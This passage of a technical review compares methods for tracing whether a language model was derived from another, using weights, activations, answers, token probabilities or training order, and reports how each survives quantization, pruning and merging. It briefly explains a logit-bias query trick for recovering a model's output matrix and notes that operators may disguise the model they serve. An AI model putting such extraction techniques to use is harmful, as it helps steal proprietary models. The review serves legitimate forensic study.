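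TrFP made no errors, while REEF reported all 672 unrelated pairs as derived. Three of the seven families are Alibaba's, so some of the unrelated pairs came from the same developer, and such pairs are usually harder to reject. TrFP's average for unrelated pairs was 0.248, well above zero, so the layers of unrelated models respond to some of the same inputs in similar ways. HuRef, which compares weights, averaged 0.003. An examiner who can compare weights directly will therefore get a clearer rejection by doing so, and TrFP is most useful for the derived models that weight comparisons miss.

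The 672 unrelated pairs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 21 pairs of families, and models within a family have similar fingerprints. If each pair of families counts as one observation, 21 correct rejections are compatible with a false positive rate as high as about 13%. The test included no two families of same-size models from the same developer, which would be the hardest to tell apart. Because base and instruction-tuned versions both served as sources, some "related" pairs are probably siblings, such as an instruction-tuned model and a separate fine-tune of the same base. The test therefore shows that TrFP recognizes common ancestry, but not that it can identify which model came first.

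Tang and colleagues also tested the three numbers separately. ρ alone identified 98.0% of related pairs and rejected every unrelated pair, while *e* alone identified 95.9% of related pairs and rejected 93.2% of unrelated ones. Using ρ and *e* together produced no errors, and δ, which can be calculated from ρ, mainly helped on heavily modified models. Scores fluctuated with 10 or 20 inputs and settled with 100 to 200. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B scored well above six unrelated models on all five datasets, which covered different subjects.

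### Whether the comparison is fair to REEF

A threshold of 0.5 is unfavorable to REEF, because a method that accepts every pair at one threshold may still rank related pairs above unrelated ones. In the test above, REEF's scores averaged 0.889 for related pairs and 0.728 for unrelated ones, so a threshold near 0.8 would have rejected many of the pairs it wrongly accepted. Some errors would have remained because the Qwen models' scores overlapped.

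Two other tests suggest that REEF does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used it to score 36 models derived from Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated ones, and got an AUC of 0.987. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged none of the unrelated models but missed 8 of the derived ones, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found at the same threshold. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used REEF to rank possible sources within a pool of 34 models, so only the order of the scores mattered. The true source came first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21, and the AUC was between 0.95 and 0.97.

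Small choices in the procedure also change the scores. *Beyond QA Matching* divides each column of activations by its standard deviation before computing CKA and reports a score of 0.816 for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Liu, Ning and colleagues report 0.923 for the same pair.

A REEF score means little on its own. The examiner also has to score many unrelated models, preferably recent ones of similar size, using the same inputs, layer and preprocessing, and see where the suspect's score falls among theirs. Even then, an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 is not enough to support an accusation. REEF is better for producing a shortlist of possible sources, which the examiner can then check by comparing weights.

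### Attention, groups of units and gradients

AttnDiff measures how a model's attention changes when a prompt is contradicted. The examiner prepares 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a statement that parallel lines never intersect and another that they always do. For each pair, the examiner records how much every token attends to every earlier one, in every head, and subtracts one prompt's attention from the other's. Keeping only the three largest singular values of each difference gives 3,072 numbers per pair for Llama-2-7B. The examiner then uses CKA to compare the two models' numbers across the 60 pairs. The subtraction cancels much of what unrelated models have in common. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' tests, unrelated models scored around 0.4 without it and below 0.23 with it.

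In a test on 69 models, AttnDiff's AUC was 0.988, practically the same as REEF's. At a threshold of 0.25, it caught all 36 derived models but also flagged 8 of the 33 unrelated ones. At 0.9, it caught 28 derived models and flagged no unrelated ones. All 36 derived models came from one source, and unrelated models scored much higher in Tang and colleagues' test, which suggests that these thresholds don't carry over to other models. AttnDiff also uses ordinary CKA, with even fewer rows than REEF, so the small-sample bias may be part of the problem. Unrelated models scored higher when AttnDiff used 15 pairs or fewer.

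FNF, the functional network fingerprint, borrows a technique from brain imaging. Liu, Ning and colleagues run ten Wikipedia passages through each model and use independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into their sources, to find 64 groups of units that become active together. They average each group's activity at each token to get a curve along the passage. They then compute the rank correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other, and use the highest of the 4,096 average correlations as the score. The formula assumes that both models split a passage into the same number of tokens, but models from different developers often don't.

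Llama 2's chat version scored 0.30 and 0.21 against Amber and OpenLLaMA, which have the same architecture but different training data. SOLAR scored 0.57 against Mistral-7B, so FNF recognized the pair that CKA missed. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.58 against the older Qwen1.5-7B and 0.54 against Qwen2.5-3B, about as high as the 0.60 between Llama 2's chat version and Vicuna, which share a base model. Liu, Ning and colleagues count the Qwen matches as successes because they want to recognize a model's family. An examiner checking whether someone copied a particular model would have to count them as likely false positives.

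TensorGuard, the method of Wu and colleagues, compares gradients. It feeds random noise *x* into a weight matrix, takes the length of the output *o* as the loss, and computes the gradient

*G* = *x*ᵀ*o* / |*o*|

It repeats this 30 times for a sample of matrices and condenses the results into 16 numbers, including the gradients' average, spread and overall size. Two of the 16 are the model's parameter count and number of layers. Extracting one fingerprint takes at least an hour on a data-center graphics card. When Wu and colleagues sorted 50 derived models among eight base models, they matched 94% to the right one.

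That result probably reflects architecture more than descent. By the formula, the overall size of *G* always equals |*x*|, the length of the noise, whatever the weights are, and that length depends on how many inputs the matrix has. The spread follows almost entirely from that size and the matrix's dimensions. All eight base models also have different parameter counts, which could have been used to match most of the derived models to their bases without any gradients. One of TensorGuard's three errors was assigning a version of Gemma-3-4B to Llama-3.2-3B. Judging by its name, that version had lost its image-processing part and so had fewer parameters than its source. A fair test would need unrelated models with identical architectures, such as Llama 2 and Amber, which the 16 numbers may not distinguish.

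## Identifying a model from its answers alone

An examiner with only query access sees only the text the suspect model returns and, on some services, the token probabilities. No query-only method reached an AUC of 0.72 in Shao and colleagues' benchmark, partly because several were designed to identify the exact version that is running, or to check whether a service runs the model it advertises, rather than to find derived models.

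### Recognizing how a model answers

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that models give unreliable answers to the question "What model are you?" SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind, probably because developers often train models on text that other companies' models wrote. An operator can also supply a false name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a user's message. But a wrong answer can still help identify a model that gives it consistently.

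LLMmap helps security testers identify which model an application uses. It asks questions that draw different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, whatever the operator's settings. Pasquini and colleagues wrote or generated about 50 candidate questions and searched for the combination that worked best. The eight they kept include "Who created you?" and harmful requests, which each model refuses in its own wording. A text-embedding model turns each question and answer into lists of numbers, and a small transformer combines the eight pairs to pick one of 42 known models.

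To train the classifier, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications for each model, with varying system prompts, sampling settings and retrieved documents. In tests on settings not used in training, it identified the right model 95% of the time with all eight questions and 90% with three. A second version produces a signature that can be stored in a database, so new models can be added without retraining. It was right 91% of the time, and 81% for models left out of its training.

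These figures measure how well LLMmap recognizes an exact version, which is a different task from finding models derived from it. Its weakest result was for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a fine-tuned version of it. LLMmap counts that as an error, but an examiner looking for derived models would want the two to match. A classifier trained to separate such pairs learns to ignore what they have in common.

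Two methods from 2026 also work from ordinary answers. *FLIPS* uses pseudo-random sequences to tell individual models apart and sends every model the same set of queries. *AdaptPrint* adapts its fingerprinting to the service's responses, whereas LLMmap always sends the same eight questions.

In *DuFFin*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) look directly for derived models using two fingerprints. For the first, they send a model prompts about safety, common sense and mathematics, and a text encoder turns each answer into a vector. They train the encoder on models of known descent so that a source's answers land close to those of its fine-tuned versions and far from those of unrelated models. The second fingerprint is a list of answers to multiple-choice questions, typically 20 in each of 14 subjects. The examiner counts how many answers differ between the source and the suspect model, giving shared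 mistakes the same weight as shared correct answers.

On 32 suspect models, the combined method had an AUC of at least 0.99 for every source. It normally also uses the average uncertainty of the answer's tokens, which requires token probabilities. Without this uncertainty measure, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.93 for Llama 3.1, stayed at 1.00 for Qwen, and rose from 0.99 to 1.00 for Mistral.

Some of the detailed results are hard to reconcile, however. For one Mistral descendant fine-tuned on code, the first fingerprint scored 0.79, the second 0.10, and the combination 1.00. These scores mean that 21% of unrelated models were closer to the source than the descendant was by the first fingerprint, and 90% by the second. At least 11% must then have been closer by both, and they would stay closer when the two distances are added, so the combination should not reach 1.00. Yan and colleagues may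 have scored the two fingerprints on different sets of models, since they held some back to train the encoder. The near-perfect AUC still needs confirmation on a larger collection.

### Testing whether two models agree too often

Model equality testing (MET), from a 2024 paper of that name by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, checks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The examiner sends the same prompts to the source and the suspect several times and scores how similar the answers are. If *k* is the similarity of two texts, *x* and *x*′ are answers from the source, and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the suspect, the test statistic is

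MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 · mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

If both models give answers with the same distribution, two answers from different models are on average as similar as two answers from the same model, so the result is close to zero. To see how far from zero the result could fall by chance, the examiner repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two models and recalculates it.

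Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by Meta's published weights. The test helps customers check whether they are getting the model they paid for. It is of little use for establishing descent, because fine-tuning is meant to change a model's answers, so a descendant should fail the test just as an unrelated model would.

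In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether the suspect model agrees with the source more often than it agrees with unrelated models, which they call controls. They send every model the same short, random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and compare only the first token of each reply. The agreement between two models, μ, is the share of prompts on which they produce the same first token.

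Suppose the examiner uses 100 prompts and three controls, and the suspect agrees with the source on 60 prompts. For each control, with agreement μᵢ, the examiner computes

*z* = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/100)

where *p* is the average of μ and μᵢ. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the suspect were really no closer to the source than to that control. Because there are several tests, Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05.

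| Control | Agreement with the suspect | *z* | p-value | Must be at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 4.26 | 0.00001 | 0.0167 |
| B | 40% | 2.83 | 0.0023 | 0.025 |
| C | 45% | 2.12 | 0.017 | 0.05 |

All three pass, so the method reports the suspect as derived. If control C had agreed with the suspect on 50 prompts, *z* would have been 1.42 and the p-value 0.08, and the method would not have reported the suspect as derived. With those percentages on 1,000 prompts, *z* would have been 4.49, and it would have.

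Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 prompts, the method found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. Results were similar with only 500 prompts when these were chosen because the known models disagreed on them.

On the benchmark of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of descendants the method found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of its reports that were correct from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, even a small difference in agreement becomes statistically significant, and small differences often have causes other than descent, such as similar training data. The p-value accounts for luck in the choice of prompts but not for a poor choice of controls. If the suspect is a medical model, for example,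 the controls should include unrelated medical models. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the reports on that benchmark were correct.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, extend the approach to suspect models with several ancestors, such as a fine-tuned version of another fine-tuned model. They measure the distance between each candidate's outputs and the suspect's on every prompt, then test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. To simulate chance, they shuffle each prompt's distances among the candidates. If the closest candidate passes the test, they add it to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the remaining candidates.

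When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 models on average. The method's mathematical guarantee limits the chance of missing an ancestor, but not the chance of listing an unrelated model. The shuffling treats all unrelated candidates as equally distant from the suspect, which is rarely true, so with enough prompts the closest of them would stand out too.

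### Searching for telltale inputs

Targeted methods look for inputs that make the source and its descendants give an answer that other models almost never give. *ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts with an easy question, such as where the sun rises, and a wrong answer, such as the north. It then searches for a prefix to the question that makes the source give that wrong answer. Such searches typically use the source's gradients to choose which token to replace next.

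Jin and colleagues build their prefixes from fragments of words and exclude key words from the target answer, because a prefix that repeated that the sun rises in the north might make many models give that answer. The resulting prefixes look like gibberish and work because of peculiarities in the source model's weights that fine-tuning tends to leave in place. Jin and colleagues prepare many such questions and compare how often the suspect model and unrelated models give the chosen wrong answers. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B gave those answers significantly more often than unrelated models did. The owner can publish the prompts as evidence afterward and search for new ones.

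TRAP applies the same principle to numbers. It asks the model for a random number and adds a suffix, found by search, that makes the source model return a number chosen in advance. An unrelated model choosing evenly among three-digit numbers would return that number about once in a thousand tries. Gubri and colleagues (2024) report that TRAP recognized its target more than 95% of the time, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. They mainly tested whether TRAP could recognize the same model again, and it did much worse on the derived models in Shao and colleagues' benchmark.

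RoFL, which Shao and colleagues describe in their survey, feeds the source model an unlikely sequence of tokens and records the response. It then adjusts the prompt until variants of the source give the same response. This search should be easier than forcing an arbitrary response chosen in advance, because the source already gives the recorded one.

These searches are slow. In a test on four related Qwen models, TRAP took about three hours, while MET and LLMmap each took less than 80 seconds. A match also doesn't show which model came first, because a prompt found on a fine-tuned model may work on its base model too.

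*CircuitPrint*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, finds groups of units inside the source model that cause particular predictions. It then writes queries that have the same effect as suppressing those units, which shifts the output in a recognizable way. The method reportedly does much better than earlier ones after heavy fine-tuning and merging, presumably because those changes don't alter the units' role.

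### What token probabilities reveal

Some interfaces return probabilities along with the text, which gives the examiner a way to test the suspect's final layer. As described earlier, a model multiplies its last hidden state *h* by an output matrix *W* to get a score, or logit, for every token:

*z* = *Wh*

*W* has one row per token in the vocabulary and *d* columns (Xu et al.). Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens and a *d* of 4,096, so its 32,000 logits depend on only 4,096 numbers. Every possible output therefore lies in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 32,000-dimensional space. The columns of *W* determine that subspace.

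For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, and the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The logits are *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₁ + *h*₂, so the third is always the sum of the first two. This model can produce the logits (2, 1, 3) but not (2, 1, 5), whatever the prompt.

The examiner knows the source's *W* and can check whether the suspect's logits fit it. The part that doesn't fit is

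*r* = *z* − *W*(*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹*W*ᵀ*z*

If the suspect has the same output matrix, *r* is zero apart from rounding error. If *z* were a random list of 32,000 numbers, *r* would be about 93% as long as *z*. But common words score high in all models, so even unrelated models don't produce random logits, and the examiner should measure the residuals of unrelated models too.

This test works even with a hidden system prompt or a retrieved document, because the prompt affects only *h* and can't move the logits out of the slice. Changing the temperature also keeps them in the slice, because it multiplies them all by the same number. Multiplying *W* by any invertible matrix *C* leaves the slice unchanged, so rotating the residual stream or altering the normalization gains doesn't hide the model. An adapter that doesn't touch the output matrix also leaves the slice unchanged, while full fine-tuning tilts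 it slightly.

Getting enough probabilities is difficult. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, which adds one dimension to the slice. For Llama-2-7B, the examiner therefore needs the probabilities of at least 4,098 tokens after a single prompt, but most services return only a few, if any.

An examiner can get around this if the interface lets customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. Raising five tokens' scores by the same large amount puts those tokens at the top of the list, where the interface reports them, without changing the differences between their scores. If one of the five is kept as a reference in every request, the examiner learns four new values per request and needs about 1,025 requests. Carlini and colleagues used queries of this kind in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the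 output matrices of commercial models up to a change of coordinates, and providers have since restricted such queries. *FLIPS* doesn't count methods that need probabilities as strictly black-box, because many services don't provide probabilities.

In 2024, Yang and Wu used this idea to fingerprint models by comparing the spaces that two models' logits span over 300 random queries. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the method scored an AUC between 0.80 and 0.95 on 17 of 18 derived models and 0.50 on the other, an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1. In theory, the separation should be cleaner when the output matrix has barely changed, so those scores may reflect how the method compares the spaces.

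### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data as evidence. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training better than earlier text. If the owner shuffled the data at random, the order is like a secret random number that leaves a faint trace in the model and in models derived from it.

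To test a suspect, the owner takes a large sample of the training texts, finds the probability the suspect gives each one, and checks whether texts seen later in training have higher probabilities. An unrelated model should show no such pattern, even if its developer used the same texts, because it would have seen them in another order, so the p-value doesn't depend on finding suitable controls. With 100,000 texts, for example, the correlation between probability rank and training position would typically be about ±0.003 by chance, and a correlation of only 0.02 would have a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.

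Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases.

To use this test, the owner must have kept the training texts and a record of when the model saw each one. The order must also have been random, since a developer who put the best text last would produce a correlation in any model that assigns good text a high probability. No unrelated model may share the order. The Pythia developers trained models of different sizes on the same data in the same order, so the test could link two of them although neither descends from the other. Anyone checking the owner's claim also needs proof that the order is genuine, because an owner could invent one that fits the suspect model. Publishing a hash of the order before any dispute would provide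 that proof.

The test also needs the suspect's probability for a given text, which the owner may have to estimate through prompting. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed two versions that work on text the suspect has already written. One needs only a few hundred tokens, but the owner has to repeat the last part of training several times with the data in different orders. The other needs no retraining but requires several hundred thousand tokens.

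*Say Shibboleth* (2026) studies how to identify the model behind an AI agent that is carrying out a cyberattack. The defender has even less evidence in this case because they can't choose the agent's inputs or read its messages, and see only what its actions do to the computer system.

### How prompts and settings disturb the signal

A service's answers depend on more than the model's weights. A system prompt becomes part of the model's input, so it changes the hidden state and every token's probability. Retrieved documents do the same, and may also supply the answer to a question meant to test the model's knowledge. Targeted prompts are especially sensitive to surrounding text because the examiner optimized them within one exact sequence of tokens, and the operator may put different text around them. Operators can also deliberately alter the answers to hide which model they are using.

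Sampling settings matter even if the text is identical. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%. Two exact copies that sample independently from these probabilities will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Lowering one copy's temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes its probabilities to 69% and 31%, so an examiner using an equality test could wrongly conclude that the copies are different models. Nikolić and colleagues avoid this by using the most likely token, which an examiner can find by repeating the prompt and counting the answers.

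These effects were moderate in the benchmark of Shao and colleagues. Ordinary system prompts, sampling settings and retrieved text lowered the AUC of the four query-only methods by at most about 0.07, compared with instruction-tuned models running normally. For example, retrieval reduced TRAP's AUC from 0.76 to 0.70.

Whether the source was a base model or an instruction-tuned one made a much larger difference. A base model has only learned to continue text, while instruction tuning teaches it to answer requests. TRAP's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.71 for base models and between 0.78 and 0.89 for instruction-tuned ones. LLMmap had an AUC of 0.26 for the base version of Gemma-2-2B, so it usually ranked unrelated models above derived ones.

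Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction-tuned models responding more consistently, while a base model may continue a question in many ways, such as by adding more questions. Another possible reason is that many descendants of a base model are chatbots, whose answers resemble those of other chatbots more than the base model's raw continuations. The choice of prompts probably contributes too. Nikolić and colleagues identified most descendants of base models by giving models unfinished text and comparing the single most likely next token, a task that both base and instruction-tuned models can do.

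## How well fingerprints survive quantization, pruning, merging and continued training

The benchmark on which query-only methods did poorly also covers methods that read weights and activations. Two other large tests include modifications that it leaves out, such as pruning. Together, the three tests show which modifications damage which fingerprints, and often why.

### The three main tests

LeaFBench, a benchmark by Shao and colleagues, contains 149 models with 1.1 billion to 14 billion parameters, from seven families: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-2-7B. Only 65 have their own weights. These are 13 base and instruction-tuned models, which also serve as the sources, and 52 modified versions from Hugging Face. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models again, each under 12 settings, such as another system prompt or sampling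 temperature. Comparing the 13 sources with all 149 models gives 1,937 pairs. More than half of these pairs add nothing to the test of a weight-based method, because these settings don't change the weights.

| Method | Evidence it uses | AUC | Derived models caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | Weights | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63% |
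| Adapted TensorGuard | Gradients | 0.798 | 37% |
| TRAP | Answers | 0.712 | 23% |
| MET | Answers | 0.654 | 36% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.632 | 25% |
| SEF | Answers | 0.581 | 28% |

(SEF is a simple baseline that Shao and colleagues wrote themselves. It turns a model's answers into vectors and averages them.)

The two weight-based methods made all their errors on one source, TinyLlama-1.1B, so a few unusual or mislabeled descendants could explain those errors. LeaFBench also tests relatively few large changes to weights. It has no pruned or upcycled models, and only a handful of its models, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, went through heavy further training.

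Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on harder cases. They collected 60 pairs of a source model and a model derived from it, ten for each of six kinds of modification, and compared their scores with those of the 90 unrelated pairs described earlier. None of the six kinds was quantization or merging, although one of the fine-tuned models, LLaMA2-13B-Estopia, appears to be a merge, because its listed training data includes the names of other models.

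The next table gives the share of derived pairs that scored above every unrelated pair. A 1% false positive rate requires this because, with only 90 pairs, even one false positive would exceed it.

| Modification | Weight cosine (PCS) | Standard deviations | HuRef | REEF | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
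| Adding images or audio | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Continued pretraining | 60% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Upcycling | 0% | 80% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Pruning | 10% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 100% |

Tang and colleagues published the scores of six methods on 18 pairs of models. They compared Llama-2-7B with six fine-tuned and six pruned descendants, three models with their quantized copies, and a merged model with its three parents. Individual scores show more than an AUC about how each modification affects a fingerprint, but a score of 0.8 is excellent for one method and unremarkable for another. Scores therefore need to be compared with the same method's average for unrelated models, which in this paper is 0.03 for the weight cosine, 0.003 for HuRef, 0.25 for TrFP, 0.73 for REEF and 0.75 for AttnDiff.

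### Changes that hardly move the weights

Light fine-tuning, adapters and reinforcement learning (training a model on scores for its answers) leave the weights close to their original values. Tang and colleagues tested three descendants of Llama-2-7B that had been further trained on between 5 million and 1.8 billion tokens. For all three, the weight cosine was at least 0.998 and HuRef's score was at least 0.994. On the nine adapter models in LeaFBench, HuRef and the standard deviations both had an AUC of 1.000, and REEF had 0.986.

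Zeng and colleagues report z-scores for AWM, which can be converted back into similarities because a perfect match scores about 355. All ten models trained with reinforcement learning scored at least 355.2, a similarity of more than 99.9%. Models extended to handle images or audio scored a little lower. The lowest was Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 290, or about 82%.

The weight cosine is probably low in these easy categories because developers often add a few tokens to the vocabulary. This lengthens the embedding matrix, so when the weights are joined into one long vector, every later number shifts out of place. Tang and colleagues avoided this by matching corresponding matrices before computing the cosine.

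REEF's failures have a different cause. Two unrelated models, Llama-2-13B and the 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, scored 96.2%, so a derived model had to score higher than that to count as detected.

### Quantization

Quantization changes the direction of the weights very little. For example, rounding the weights (0.82, −0.41, 0.13, −0.67) to multiples of 0.12 gives (0.84, −0.36, 0.12, −0.72). All four numbers change, but the cosine between the two lists is

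1.3344 / √(1.3063 × 1.3680) = 0.998

The same holds for large matrices. If rounding errors spread evenly over a step of width *s*, their mean square is *s*²/12. For weights with standard deviation σ, the cosine is then about

1/√(1 + *s*²/(12σ²))

Quantizing a model's weights to four bits leaves 16 possible values. If these span six standard deviations of the weights, adjacent values are 0.4 standard deviations apart, and the cosine similarity between the original and quantized weights is about 0.993. With eight bits over the same range, the similarity is about 0.99998.

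Errors this small barely affect fingerprints that depend on the weights. Rounding to 4 bits increases each matrix's standard deviation by less than 1%, and by a similar proportion in every layer, so the curves that Yoon and colleagues compare keep their shape. HuRef and the standard deviations both had an AUC of 1.000 on LeaFBench's nine quantized models. When Thakur and Khoury quantized their small GPT-2 models to 8 and 6 bits, the centered residual signature stayed at 0.999.

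Spectral fingerprints have the protection of Weyl's inequality, which limits how far a small change can move a singular value. SELF's eigenvalues have a weaker guarantee. In the SELF paper, Zhang and colleagues give the limit for a small change Δ as approximately

|change in λ| ≤ ‖Δ‖ / |*y*\**x*|

Here ‖Δ‖ is the largest singular value of the change, and *x* and *y* are the right and left eigenvectors for the eigenvalue λ, scaled to length 1. If *x* and *y* are nearly at right angles, the denominator is close to zero, and a small rounding error could change the eigenvalue a lot.

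In practice, the file format causes more trouble than the rounding. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds a matrix in stages and adjusts the weights it hasn't reached yet to compensate for the error so far. A 4-bit GPTQ file stores whole-number codes, packed eight to a 32-bit integer, along with a step size and a zero point for each group of weights. The examiner has to recover the weights with

weight = step × (code − zero point)

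With a step of 0.12 and a zero point of 8, the four rounded weights above become the codes 15, 5, 9 and 2. The cosine between these codes and the original weights is only 0.48, although the file still contains nearly all the information in those weights. Packing also changes the matrix's shape, which is why Tang and colleagues left the weight cosine out of their quantization test. An examiner can solve this problem by unpacking the file.

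HuRef scored 0.98 or higher on two of the three quantized models but 0.007 on the third, OLMo-2-7B. This may also be a packing problem, since a mistake in unpacking the weights for HuRef is more likely than a real loss of similarity. Rounding could not reduce a score from 1 to almost nothing in a model that still works, and activation methods gave that copy a normal score, so the model loaded correctly.

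REEF did worse on quantized models than the size of the rounding errors would suggest. Its three scores were 0.73, 0.84 and 0.85, and the lowest is no better than its average for unrelated models. In LeaFBench, its AUC was 0.991 for instruction-tuned models but 0.851 for the nine quantized models, which were all made from instruction-tuned ones. CKA, the similarity measure REEF uses, depends mainly on the few directions in which activations vary most, so errors along those directions may affect the score heavily. TrFP's scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.92.

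Quantization alters a model's answers less than any other weight change, because it is meant to preserve them. TRAP's AUC was 0.74 on quantized models and 0.62 on fine-tuned ones. The other query-only methods stayed below 0.60 on both.

### Pruning

Unstructured pruning usually zeroes the smallest weights, which contribute least to the length of the weight vector. Zeroing the two smallest of the four example weights leaves (0.82, 0, 0, −0.67), whose cosine with the original is 0.93. The cosine is the square root of the fraction of the sum of squared weights that remains after pruning. For normally distributed weights, removing the smallest half keeps 93% of that sum, for a cosine of 0.96. Removing a random half would give a cosine of 0.71.

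Thakur and Khoury removed 30%, 50% and 70% of the weights from their GPT-2 models. The lowest score for a pruned model was 0.855, compared with at most 0.004 for unrelated models. They also removed 85% of the weights from small networks that aren't language models. The lowest score for a derived network was then 0.58, compared with at most 0.20 for unrelated networks.

Structured pruning also shifts the positions of the weights that remain. If someone deletes −0.41 from the example, the other three weights keep their values, but a comparison by position now matches the original −0.41 with 0.13 and the original 0.13 with −0.67.

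Sheared-LLaMA is a pair of models pruned from Llama-2-7B. Tang and colleagues scored the 1.3-billion-parameter version at three stages: immediately after pruning, after its developers had trained it further to repair the damage, and after it was then fine-tuned on conversations.

| Method | After pruning | After further pretraining | After conversation fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cosine | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
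| HuRef | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| REEF | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| AttnDiff | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TrFP | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The weight cosine immediately fell to the level of unrelated models. HuRef kept part of its signal because each of its products is a sum over internal units, so removing units removes only some of the terms. Embeddings for the same tokens also let the examiner compare models of different widths. The repair training then lowered HuRef's score by another third. TrFP compares only lengths, so it doesn't need matching widths.

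Of TrFP's three quantities, the distance from the starting point contributed the most. Used alone, it averaged 0.88 on the pruned models. The change in update strength between neighboring layers averaged only 0.31, as expected when pruning changes which layers are neighbors.

The results for the larger Sheared-LLaMA appear to contain an error. After the conversation fine-tuning, REEF's score rose from 0.67 to 0.9992 and TrFP's from 0.91 to 0.9996. Training a pruned model on conversations can't plausibly restore a near-perfect match with the unpruned original. HuRef and the weight cosine hardly changed at that step, so the activation methods, REEF and TrFP, may have been run on the wrong model.

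AWM avoids most of the problem by using the embeddings to work out which positions remain. Its z-score for the final 1.3-billion-parameter Sheared-LLaMA was 298, or a similarity of about 84%. The hardest of its 60 pairs was Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and retrained with the larger model's output scores as a guide. Although AWM's z-score for this pair was 12, the similarity was only about 3.8%, compared with 1.5% for the highest unrelated pair. HuRef's z-score was 0.33, so it missed the relationship. The centered residual signature can't compare such models because it requires both to have the same width and number of layers.

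### Merging and upcycling

Averaging the weights of related models preserves what they share. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model *W*₀ and get *W*₀ + Δ₁ and *W*₀ + Δ₂. The average is

*W*₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2

Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base keeps the base weights in full and halves each developer's changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are equally long and at right angles to each other, their average is 71% as long as either one, so the merged model is closer to the base than its parents are. If the changes are also a tenth as long as the base weights and at right angles to them, each parent has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the base, and the merged model has 0.9975.

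Tang and colleagues tested EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of three models that other developers had fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. Compared with each of its three parents, it had a weight cosine of at least 0.9988, a HuRef score of at least 0.929 and a REEF score between 0.89 and 0.93. Its TrFP scores were lower, at about 0.80. Tang and colleagues attribute this to merging, which mixes the parents' layer-by-layer behavior and leaves the result somewhat different from each of them. On LeaFBench's nine merged models, the fingerprint based on standard deviations had an AUC of 1.000, HuRef 0.985 and REEF 0.936.

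These scores show that the merged model comes from Mistral-7B, but they can't show which fine-tuned versions went into it. In the example above, the merged model has a cosine of 0.9975 with each parent and 0.993 with a third fine-tuned version that wasn't used in the merge. Tang and colleagues didn't include such a model as a control.

A source model is harder to recognize in a merge when it contributed little. Thakur and Khoury note that their score falls as the source's share of the merged model shrinks, and SELF's main miss on LeaFBench was a merge with a small contribution from the source.

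Upcycling damages a fingerprint only if it uses the parts that change. Upcycling turns the feed-forward blocks into experts but usually keeps the embeddings and attention matrices. AWM uses only embeddings, queries and keys, and it detected all ten upcycled models. The weight cosine detected none, because the new feed-forward matrices have no single counterpart in the source model. One of HuRef's three products has the same problem, but HuRef still detected nine.

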